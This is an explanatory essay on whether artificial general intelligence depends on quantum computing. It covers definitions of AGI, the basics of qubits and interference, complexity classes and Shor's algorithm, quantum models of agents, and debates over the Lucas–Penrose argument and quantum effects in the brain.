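# Does artificial general intelligence depend on quantum computing?

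## What would it mean for AGI to depend on quantum computing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A quantum computer calculates with quantum states, such as those of single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, instead of the definite 0s and 1s of ordinary electronics. Today's leading AI models run on classical (non-quantum) computers, including the graphics chips (GPUs) in AI data centres, but some people think AGI will need quantum hardware. Others think the two technologies have little to do with each other.

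The two sides often argue about different claims, partly because "AGI" has no settled meaning and partly because "depends on" can mean anything from "is impossible without" to "would come a bit sooner with".

### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a conference paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it again in the early 2000s, when he and the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of task, not just the one they were trained for. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts this history and collects the rival definitions that followed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly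 defined it as technology able to generate $100 billion in profits. Expert surveys have often used a related idea, high-level machine intelligence, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

AGI can also be defined using psychologists' tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to equal or beat a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of mental skills. It splits those skills into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The score is well out of date, but it shows that a system can be far better than most people at one thing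 and hopeless at another. A definition of AGI has to specify how much such weaknesses matter.

A definition that compares machines with people also has to specify which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot work as a formal definition, because humans differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks, way of adding up abilities, or fixed budget of time and tools for the comparison. That seems right, though many useful concepts are imprecise. People also confuse breadth with level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Judging by breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago. Others now use "AGI" to mean something smarter than any human, or something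 conscious.

These disagreements intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The test's makers had already warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and there is no generally accepted test for it.

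The answer depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. Astra runs on classical chips, so anyone who considers it an AGI must conclude that AGI doesn't require quantum computing. The question remains open for people who think an AGI must be conscious, because some theories tie consciousness to quantum physics. The definition at the top is about doing intellectual work and doesn't require consciousness.

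### How a quantum computer works

The basic unit is the qubit. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit's state is a weighted combination of the two, which physicists call a superposition and write as

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$$

The weights α and β are called amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, they can be negative or complex (with a real and an imaginary part). Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude, $|\alpha|^2$ for 0 and $|\beta|^2$ for 1, and these probabilities add up to 1.

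So far this could describe a coin under a cup. What separates a qubit from a random bit, as *An Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022) explains, is interference: amplitudes can cancel. One qubit is enough to see it. Take an operation called the Hadamard gate, which does the following:

$$|0\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\right), \qquad |1\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\right)$$

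A qubit that starts at 0 and passes through the gate once gives 0 or 1 with equal chance when measured. Suppose that 0 is the right answer and 1 the wrong one. If the qubit passes through the gate a second time before it is measured, two paths lead to the wrong answer. The qubit can stay at 0 in the first step and go to 1 in the second, which contributes an amplitude of $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} = +\tfrac12$. Or it can go to 1 first and stay there, which contributes $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\times\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = -\tfrac12$. The sum is zero, so the wrong answer never appears. The two paths to 0 contribute $+\tfrac12$ each and add up to 1, so the right answer appears every time.

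With amplitudes, opening a second route to an outcome can make that outcome less likely. This can't happen with a coin, because the probabilities of different routes to a result only add, and after two flips the coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this difference between amplitudes and ordinary probabilities near the start of his lecture notes, *Lecture 1, Tues Jan 17*.

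Describing the state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every possible string of 0s and 1s, and a single operation can change all of them. Measuring the qubits, however, gives only one string. If 20 qubits are in an equal superposition of all 1,048,576 possible answers, measuring them gives one answer at random, which is no better than guessing. Popular accounts usually skip these details and say that a quantum computer "tries every answer at once". In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, Aaronson calls this picture the fundamental misstep of popular writing on the subject. A useful algorithm has to arrange the amplitudes so that the paths to each wrong answer cancel and the paths to the right one reinforce each other, without knowing the right answer in advance. Peter Shor found such an arrangement in 1994 for factoring large numbers, which threatens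 much of the encryption used online. Researchers have since found others, but each exploits some special mathematical structure in its problem.

No single number describes how much faster a quantum computer is, because a quantum algorithm can improve how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If the best classical method takes 2ⁿ steps and a quantum one takes n², then at n = 100 the classical method needs about 10³⁰ steps and the quantum one needs 10,000. For small problems, the quantum machine may well be slower and more expensive.

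A quantum computer has a quantum advantage when it does a task better than any known classical method, in time, memory or some other stated resource. Spiropulu and Neven use a stricter definition in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They require the problem to be tractable for a quantum computer and intractable for a classical one, where tractable means that the resources needed grow no faster than a power of the problem's size. Under either definition, a claimed advantage may not hold up, because proving that no fast classical method exists is extremely hard. Several supposed quantum speedups have vanished when somebody found a classical algorithm that performed about as well.

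### Why errors matter so much

A stray electric field or a little heat can disturb the qubit between the two Hadamard gates in the earlier example. If the disturbance carries away a record of whether the qubit was 0 or 1, it acts as a measurement. The qubit takes a definite value, the second gate turns that value into an equal chance of 0 or 1, and the wrong answer comes up half the time. Physicists call this leakage of information decoherence, and it destroys the cancellation that gives a quantum computer its advantage.

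The risk of error grows with the length of a quantum calculation. If each operation has one chance in a thousand of going wrong, a program of 10,000 operations has about one chance in 22,000 of finishing without an error. Engineers also can't check progress by looking at the qubits, because that would measure them and disturb the calculation.

The only known way around this is quantum error correction, which spreads the information of one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, across the joint state of dozens or even thousands of physical ones. The machine takes measurements that reveal whether an error has happened without revealing the stored value, and a classical program works out what to repair. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects errors fast enough to run long calculations reliably. The number of physical qubits in a machine is therefore a poor guide to which algorithms it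 can run, and progress in hardware is a separate matter from what the theory allows.

### Four claims about dependence

People who say that AGI depends on quantum computing, or that it doesn't, could mean any of these:

1. Impossibility: no classical computer could ever be an AGI, however large it is and however long it runs.
2. Infeasibility: a classical AGI is possible in principle, but it would be hopelessly slow or expensive.
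3. Acceleration: classical computers can get there, and quantum computers would only bring the date forward.
4. Independence: neither technology needs the other, though each may help or hinder the other along the way.

Impossibility implies infeasibility, and independence rules out both. Acceleration and independence are compatible, since a shortcut is not a requirement.

While writing an article on automation, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong started a thread called *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* to find out whether anyone believed the strong versions of the claim. He had heard the suggestion a couple of times, always from interested amateurs rather than academics, and did not believe it himself. Most replies were dismissive, including a mock proof that AI needs quantum computing because intelligence and quantum computing are both magical.

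But the thread did include a believer, the philosopher David Pearce. He thinks that quantum coherence in the brain solves the binding problem, the puzzle of how separate brain processes make up one unified experience, and that classical computers will always be "insentient zombies, not unitary minds". Taken alone, that is a claim about consciousness, and a zombie that does most intellectual work as well as people would still be an AGI in the sense used here. But Pearce's theory also predicts that digital machines will never *efficiently* perform complex real-world tasks that need binding. The word "efficiently" makes this closer to a claim of infeasibility than of impossibility.

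Such views have also reached policy circles. In *Quantum Event Horizon*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum with an attached paper dated June 2025, Mauritz Kop writes that "many experts" believe AGI will require a synthesis of AI and quantum computing. He doesn't name them, so the post is better evidence that the idea is circulating than that experts believe it. In the same sentence, Kop also moves from the claim that AGI requires quantum computing to the much weaker claim that AI needs it "to reach its full potential".

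To show that AGI is impossible without quantum computing, someone would have to identify intellectual work that people and quantum computers could do but no classical computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. Finding quantum effects in the brain would not be enough, since transistors in classical computers rely on quantum effects too. Even if the brain did compute with qubits, an AI might reach the same results by another route, as a commenter in the LessWrong thread observed. A general method for reproducing any quantum computation on a classical machine, however slowly, would remove the reason to think that quantum hardware could make AGI possible where classical hardware could not, as would a single working AGI on ordinary chips.

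The infeasibility claim is harder to pin down, and another commenter in the thread defended it as a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about. The analogy is with code-breaking. A classical computer could in principle factor the numbers that protect online payments, but not in any useful time, and perhaps the same is true of AI. On Physics Forums, ElliotSmith makes this claim in *Is quantum computing the key to achieving an AGI?*, saying that AGI needs an "astronomical" amount of computing power that classical machines can't supply. The reply he got was that nobody knows how to build an AGI even in principle, and faster hardware doesn't fix that.

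If a core ingredient of general intelligence had a large quantum advantage and no good classical approximation, that would be evidence that AGI is infeasible on classical computers. A good approximation might be enough, since people do most of their thinking with rough answers. A stall in classical AI, with costs rising steeply and abilities flat, would also support the claim, although it could have other causes. Steady gains on classical chips at falling cost would count against it. The claim also needs to specify a budget and a date, or its proponents can revise it every time computers get cheaper.

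Spiropulu and Neven are the most prominent advocates of combining AI with quantum computing. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. They predict that the two will have merged into "Quantum AI" by the time AI turns one hundred, which they put about 25 years away, and they hope that quantum hardware will curb the rising cost of training large models. They also say that AI with quantum resources will have abilities that AI on classical hardware can't have. None of these claims implies that AGI requires a quantum computer. Their example is factoring a 2,048-bit number, which they estimate would take hours on a quantum computer and trillions of years on a classical supercomputer. No human can do this either, so the example has little bearing on what AI needs to match people, though it is relevant to how far AI might eventually surpass them.

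Quantum computing would accelerate AGI only if it sped up a step that is holding AI back, by enough to outweigh its overhead, and arrived before AGI did. An indirect route would also count, for instance if quantum simulations led to better materials for ordinary chips.

Independence means that neither AGI nor quantum computing depends on the other. A sound argument that AGI is impossible or infeasible without quantum computing would refute it. So would a demonstration that nobody can build a large quantum computer without very capable AI, which is roughly the other half of Kop's view, that "quantum needs AI". Engineers already use machine learning to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum processor, and Spiropulu and Neven report that one such system, AlphaQubit, beat the best methods designed by people. Machine learning helps, but whether it ever becomes necessary depends on how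 well other methods work without it.

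## Can a quantum computer solve problems that an ordinary computer cannot?

Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can solve any problem that a quantum computer can. The difference is in how much time and memory a calculation takes, which is sometimes enormous. The claim that AGI is impossible without quantum computing is therefore wrong, and anyone who still thinks AGI depends on it has to argue that an ordinary computer would need too much time or memory.

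### What any computer can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. The machine is very simple, but it can run any program that a modern computer can. The logician Alonzo Church arrived at the same set of solvable problems using a different method. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything that a person can work out by following a definite step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every realistic model of computation that researchers have proposed since then solves the same problems or fewer.

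Neither kind of computer can solve every problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A quantum computer can't do this either, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer and would then be able to do it too.

A classical program can imitate a quantum computer using arithmetic. It stores the 2ⁿ amplitudes that describe *n* qubits, one for each string of *n* bits. To apply a Hadamard gate to one qubit, it pairs the strings that differ only in that qubit's bit. It then replaces each pair's amplitudes, *a* for the string with 0 and *b* for the string with 1, with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Other gates use different weights. After the last gate, the program squares the size of each amplitude to get that string's probability and picks one string at random using those probabilities.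 Its answers occur with the same frequencies as the quantum computer's, to whatever precision the programmer wants.

The list becomes too long to store as qubits are added. Each amplitude takes 16 bytes, eight for its real part and eight for its imaginary part. Thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Every extra qubit doubles the total, so 50 qubits need about 18 petabytes, roughly a million times as much. For 300 qubits, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

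A slower method needs far less memory. The program can follow one path through the calculation at a time, as in the earlier two-gate example. It adds each path's contribution to a running total and reuses the same memory for the next path. A calculation with 1,000 Hadamard gates can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, so the sum would take far longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually finish.

If somebody built an AGI on a quantum computer, a classical computer simulating it would give the same answers to the same questions with the same probabilities, though it would be uselessly slow. To show that AGI is impossible on a classical computer regardless of speed, someone would have to find physics that no computer can simulate, which Roger Penrose proposes is at work in the brain. Standard quantum computers don't use any such physics.

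Quantum computing challenges a stronger version of the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can imitate any physically reasonable computer without slowing down by more than a power of the problem's size. This version is false if large quantum computers work as expected and problems such as factoring are hard for classical machines.

### What theorists have and haven't proved

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of that length. Four classes matter here:

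- BPP: problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every input. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as anyone likes.
- BQP: the same, but for a quantum computer.
- PSPACE: problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
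- EXP: problems that a classical computer can solve in a number of steps up to 2 raised to a polynomial.

Each class contains the one before it:

$$\text{BPP} \subseteq \text{BQP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP}$$

The first inclusion holds because a quantum computer can run ordinary logic and can toss fair coins by measuring a qubit after a Hadamard gate. The path-by-path method proves the second. The third holds because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible internal states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must repeat a state and then loop forever.

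Nobody has proved that any of these three inclusions is strict, so BPP and BQP could be equal. In that case, every problem that is tractable for a quantum computer would also be tractable for a classical one. Theorists do know that EXP is larger than P, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time without random numbers. Since P is contained in BPP, at least one inclusion in the chain from P to EXP must be strict, but nobody knows which.

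Most experts expect BPP and BQP to differ. Part of the evidence comes from "black-box" problems, in which an algorithm can look up values of an unknown function but can't see how the function works. One such problem, Forrelation, is to detect a correlation between one function and the frequency pattern of another. A quantum computer can solve it with few queries. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Tal et al., 2026) proves that a classical computer can't solve it with a polynomial number of queries, even if it can question an all-powerful but untrustworthy adviser. Black-box results don't automatically carry over to ordinary problems, though. Without a black box, a classical computer with such an adviser can solve every problem in BQP, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More*.

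A proof that BPP and BQP differ would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE, which no one has proved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture, and he thought that P ≠ NP itself might follow soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE, but it would not settle whether BPP and BQP differ.

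A gap between BPP and BQP would mean that quantum computers can solve some problem that classical computers can't solve in any reasonable time. To conclude that AGI depends on quantum computing, someone would still have to show that general intelligence requires solving such a problem.

### What makes factoring special

Shor's factoring algorithm is the best-known candidate for such a problem. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say 7, and look at the remainders when its successive powers are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, and then start again, so the pattern has length 4. That means 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. Those are the factors. (Some starting numbers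 don't work, in which case the algorithm tries another.)

A classical computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the pattern, which may have hundreds of digits for the numbers used in encryption. The quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and calculates the remainder for each. It then applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the paths to most measurement results cancel. The remaining results reveal the length of the pattern. This works because the remainders repeat exactly across the whole range.

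People usually call this speedup exponential, although the running time of the best published classical methods grows somewhat more slowly than that. The speedup is also only over *known* classical methods. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor on classical computers, as Newsroom America reported in *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). If the rumour were true, quantum computing would lose its most famous example of a speedup, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation.

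Much better evidence that large speedups need special structure came that same month, when an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns algorithms that read bits of a very long input and then answer yes or no. If a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries to the input, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. According to the theorem, any such polynomial that isn't nearly constant has at least one bit with a substantial influence on its value. A classical algorithm can read that bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on. After a polynomial number of reads, it can predict the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out speedups on random bits, which most specialists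 already doubted were possible.

Cryptography offers another example. Some newer encryption schemes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Designers often choose lattices with extra symmetry because they allow shorter keys. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI at Anthropic, that solves some problems on these symmetric lattices in not much more than polynomial time. The algorithm is so far too slow to be practical, and lattices without the symmetry are apparently still safe.

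### Does thinking have this kind of structure?

Understanding a paragraph, planning a trip and finding a bug in a program aren't problems about random bits, so the new theorem doesn't rule out a quantum speedup for them. They have structure, but it doesn't look like the kind that Shor's algorithm uses, which is an exact pattern repeating across an exponentially long list. The regularities of language are approximate and full of exceptions, and nobody has found anything like that pattern in them. Factoring also requires an exact answer, while a rough answer to most other problems is still useful. This doesn't prove that a large speedup is impossible, but people who believe in one haven't yet explained what would produce it.

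Chemistry and materials science are the clearest exceptions, since quantum computers are well suited to predicting the behavior of many interacting electrons. But human chemists can't do that in their heads either. They use instruments and computers, and an AGI running on classical chips could send the same calculations to a quantum computer. The AI systems behind the lattice algorithm and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof ran on classical hardware, so even research on quantum algorithms doesn't seem to require an AI that runs on a quantum computer.

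In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) argues that quantum computers speed up only some kinds of calculation. A quantum computer could run a mobile-phone game, but it would take the same steps as an ordinary phone, and each step would be far slower because today's qubits switch much more slowly than transistors. A quantum computer is worth using only when interference reduces the number of steps, or when qubits can keep track of something that would not fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

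Orzel also questions a more tempting argument, that quantum computers may suit AI because neural networks and quantum mechanics both use linear algebra, the mathematics of lists of numbers and the operations that transform them. He replies that it isn't at all clear that AI involves the right *kind* of linear algebra. That is fair, but it leaves the question open, and it doesn't justify his advice to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI. His argument refutes the idea that quantum computers would speed up AI simply because they are fast, but it can't rule out a speedup for some particular step in training or running a model.

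### Would a quantum AGI be a different kind of mind?

A small theoretical literature sets speed aside and asks how an intelligent agent would differ if its memory and reasoning were themselves quantum. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, separate the kind of agent from the kind of hardware, which gives four combinations:

| | Classical hardware | Quantum hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Classical agent | An ordinary AI program on ordinary chips | An ordinary AI program running on qubits |
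| Quantum agent | A simulation of a quantum agent | An agent whose hardware and algorithms are both quantum |

These papers mainly cover the bottom-right box. The bottom-left box matters more to the claim that artificial general intelligence depends on quantum computing, because it already allows for a quantum agent on classical hardware. The papers describe an unfamiliar type of agent, but they don't show that general intelligence requires one.

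The most ambitious of them starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that Marcus Hutter introduced around 2000. AIXI acts in cycles. It takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and updates its beliefs about the world. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and favours the simple ones:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

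*a* stands for the agent's actions and *e* for the observations and rewards it receives over *m* cycles. Each ν is a possible environment, which assigns probabilities to those observations and rewards, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Ten extra bits of program length reduce an environment's starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. As evidence arrives, environments that predicted it badly lose weight. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining cycles.

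No machine, including a quantum computer, can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce an output, and Turing's result rules that out.

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with ones a quantum computer generates, and its beliefs with a quantum state that changes with each measurement. The resulting agent is still uncomputable, and Perrier calls it "impractical to implement". He leaves open whether it would reliably learn the truth about its environment, and he doesn't know in general when it would beat the classical version.

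Part of Perrier's case is that classical AIXI could never learn about some quantum phenomena. Consider a game in which two separated players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. They win if their replies match, except that when both received a 1 the replies must differ. Players without quantum resources can win at most 75% of the time, while players who share entangled qubits (qubits whose joint state can't be split into separate ones) can win about 85%. Perrier argues that AIXI would give such results zero probability. This seems mistaken, because in his example a single agent chooses both players' measurements and sees both results, and a short classical program with access to both choices can generate results at the quantum rate. More generally, if a short program can specify a quantum environment, classical AIXI can represent that environment by adding a simulator of fixed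 length to the program.

The differences are more real when an agent stores its own thoughts in qubits. One comes from contextuality, the fact that quantum measurements can't all be revealing answers that existed beforehand. Nine particular measurements on a pair of qubits can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, each with a result of +1 or −1. According to quantum mechanics, the three results in any row multiply to +1, as do those in each of the first two columns, but those in the third column multiply to −1. No one can fill in the grid in advance, because multiplying all nine numbers row by row would give +1, while multiplying them column by column would give −1. Perrier and Bennett conclude that a quantum agent's knowledge can't in general be a list of facts that are true or false regardless of how the agent consults them.

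The no-cloning theorem poses a more practical problem, since it means that no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A classical agent can back up its memory, try several plans on separate copies, or inspect its own program and rewrite it. A quantum agent can't do these things with unknown quantum contents, and measuring them may change them. It also can't reread quantum evidence, because measuring the evidence uses it up. The theorem applies only to unknown states, so an agent that has kept a record of how to prepare a state can prepare it again. Perrier and Bennett add that today's qubits keep their states for microseconds to milliseconds, much less time than an agent usually needs to interact with its environment, so error correction would have to run throughout.

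Perrier (2025), in *Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence*, describes classical and quantum agents using the mathematics that physicists use for energy and motion, with separate terms for learning, reasoning and sensing. In the quantum agent, unlike the classical one, these terms can interfere with one another, so observing the world may disturb what the agent is learning. He suggests that quantum effects might help an agent search for good settings, but he illustrates the scheme with a toy system of four qubits and does not measure performance.

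An appendix to *Quantum AIXI* describes the clearest potential advantage. Perrier imagines an environment in which the agent chooses how photons enter a random optical network and then observes where they come out. To choose well, the agent needs accurate probabilities for the different results. He argues that no classical agent could calculate these in polynomial time unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. But he says that in environments with little entanglement, an efficient classical agent can nearly match the quantum one. Most human intellectual work seems to take place in environments much more like the second kind.

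## Does human intelligence depend on quantum effects in the brain?

Human intelligence probably doesn't depend on quantum effects in the brain, and even if it did, that wouldn't show that machines need quantum computers. The argument from the brain is that people have general intelligence and their brains use quantum effects, so a machine with general intelligence must use them too.

Quantum effects in the brain would by themselves be weak evidence that intelligence depends on quantum computing, since the transistors in classical computers rely on quantum effects too. Living things may also use subtler quantum effects, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) mentions photosynthesis and the magnetic sense of birds. For intelligence to depend on quantum computing, the brain would have to hold information in quantum states, process it through interference, and gain an ability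 from this that no classical process could supply.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known case for a quantum brain began with logic, not neuroscience. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this limit into an argument that minds aren't machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in books of 1989 and 1994. It runs as follows:

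1. Suppose that a program could prove everything about arithmetic that a human mathematician can. Its axioms and rules form a formal system, S.
2. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when S cannot prove it.
3. If S could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which is the opposite of G. S would contradict itself.
4. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, and G is true.
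5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. The program can't prove G, so the mathematician isn't the program.

Adding G to the program's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own.

The weak point is step 5. The reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. But S is, by assumption, the mathematician's own reasoning, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People generally trust their own reasoning anyway, but a program could also rely on its own reasoning without a proof.

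Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He added, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, that anything can be proved from a contradiction, so an inconsistent mind would believe anything, whereas people don't believe, for example, that they live on Mars. This isn't very convincing, because someone could hold contradictory beliefs without noticing or drawing further conclusions from them, and programs can correct mistakes too. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected that the system behind human reasoning may be so complicated that nobody could ever work out its G.

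In Penrose's 1994 version, the mathematician herself assumes that her reasoning is some system F. She knows that her reasoning is sound (it proves only truths), so under this assumption F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that her reasoning is F. She can therefore see that the Gödel statement for F′ is true. But under the assumption, F′ can prove everything she can see to be true, and it can't prove that statement. Penrose concludes that her reasoning isn't F, whatever F may be.

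The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the premise that she knows she is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the assumption that she is F. Penrose answers that mathematicians do make mistakes, but can correct them and tell them apart from "unassailable" truths. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague, and pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained an error that nobody found for 11 years. Penrose can say that Kempe's proof was never unassailable, but it is hard to see how a mathematician in 1885 could have known that.

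Most logicians reject the argument. Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020) proves general theorems against both Lucas's version and Penrose's. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even a successful version of Lucas's argument would have little bearing on AGI, because he claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. An AI that did most intellectual work as well as people would still be an AGI even if it couldn't prove its own Gödel statement.

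### Physics that quantum computers don't have

Penrose concluded from the Gödel argument that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Since classical computers can simulate standard quantum ones, the argument would rule out AGI on both kinds of computer or on neither. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes Penrose and others as arguing that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain, but on Penrose's view a quantum computer couldn't do it either.

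Penrose suggests that the missing process is the collapse of quantum states. He proposes that gravity makes superpositions collapse to a definite state even when nothing measures them, and that no computation can reproduce the outcome. Nobody has observed such a collapse or written down the rule that would determine the outcomes.

With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose placed this process in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many of them together act as a quantum computer until they collapse. Each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. The time before it happens is

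$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small fixed number from quantum physics, and $E_G$ is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two superposed arrangements of mass. More tubulins mean more energy and a quicker collapse. A billion tubulins would take half a second and 20 billion would take 25 milliseconds, which matches a 40-per-second rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that some researchers link to consciousness.

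*A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the Gödel argument and the microtubule theory completely distinct issues. Finding a quantum computer in the brain wouldn't fix the logic of the Gödel argument, and it wouldn't reveal any non-computable physics unless quantum collapse also worked as Penrose imagines.

### How long could a quantum state last in the brain?

Brains are warm and wet, and any collision with a molecule can end a quantum superposition by carrying away information about it. Tegmark estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions cross the membrane when a neuron fires, so in the superposition each of them would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, and with so many ions, the superposition would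 last around 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

Tegmark estimated that a quantum superposition of electrical disturbances traveling along a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thinking behave classically.

Defenders of Orch OR agreed about the neurons but not about the microtubules. According to Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Tegmark had analysed a theory that nobody held. They discuss his formula for the survival time:

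$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\, a^3 \sqrt{mkT}}{N q_e^2\, s}$$

In this formula, *m* is the mass of a nearby ion, *a* is its distance from the quantum state, *N* is the number of units of charge $q_e$ in that state, *T* is the temperature, and $\epsilon_0$ and *k* are physical constants. The dispute is mainly about *s*, the distance between the superposed positions. Tegmark used 24 nanometres, roughly the width of a microtubule. Orch OR requires the atomic nuclei to separate only by about their own width, a femtometre, which is around ten million times smaller. That change alone lengthens the state's survival time from 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. With further corrections for how tubulin's charge is arranged, Hagan and colleagues reached 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also noticed that the formula gives longer survival at higher temperatures, when heat should shorten it.

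These criticisms of Tegmark's calculation are reasonable, but 10⁻⁴ seconds was still 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR then needed. To close the gap, Tegmark's critics proposed that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around microtubules in an orderly state, and that a gel of another protein, actin, adds further protection. They estimated that coherence could then last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, but they did not measure it. Rosa and Faber disagreed with both sides in *Quantum Models of Mind*. They thought that decoherence ruled out Orch OR, but not every quantum theory of the brain.

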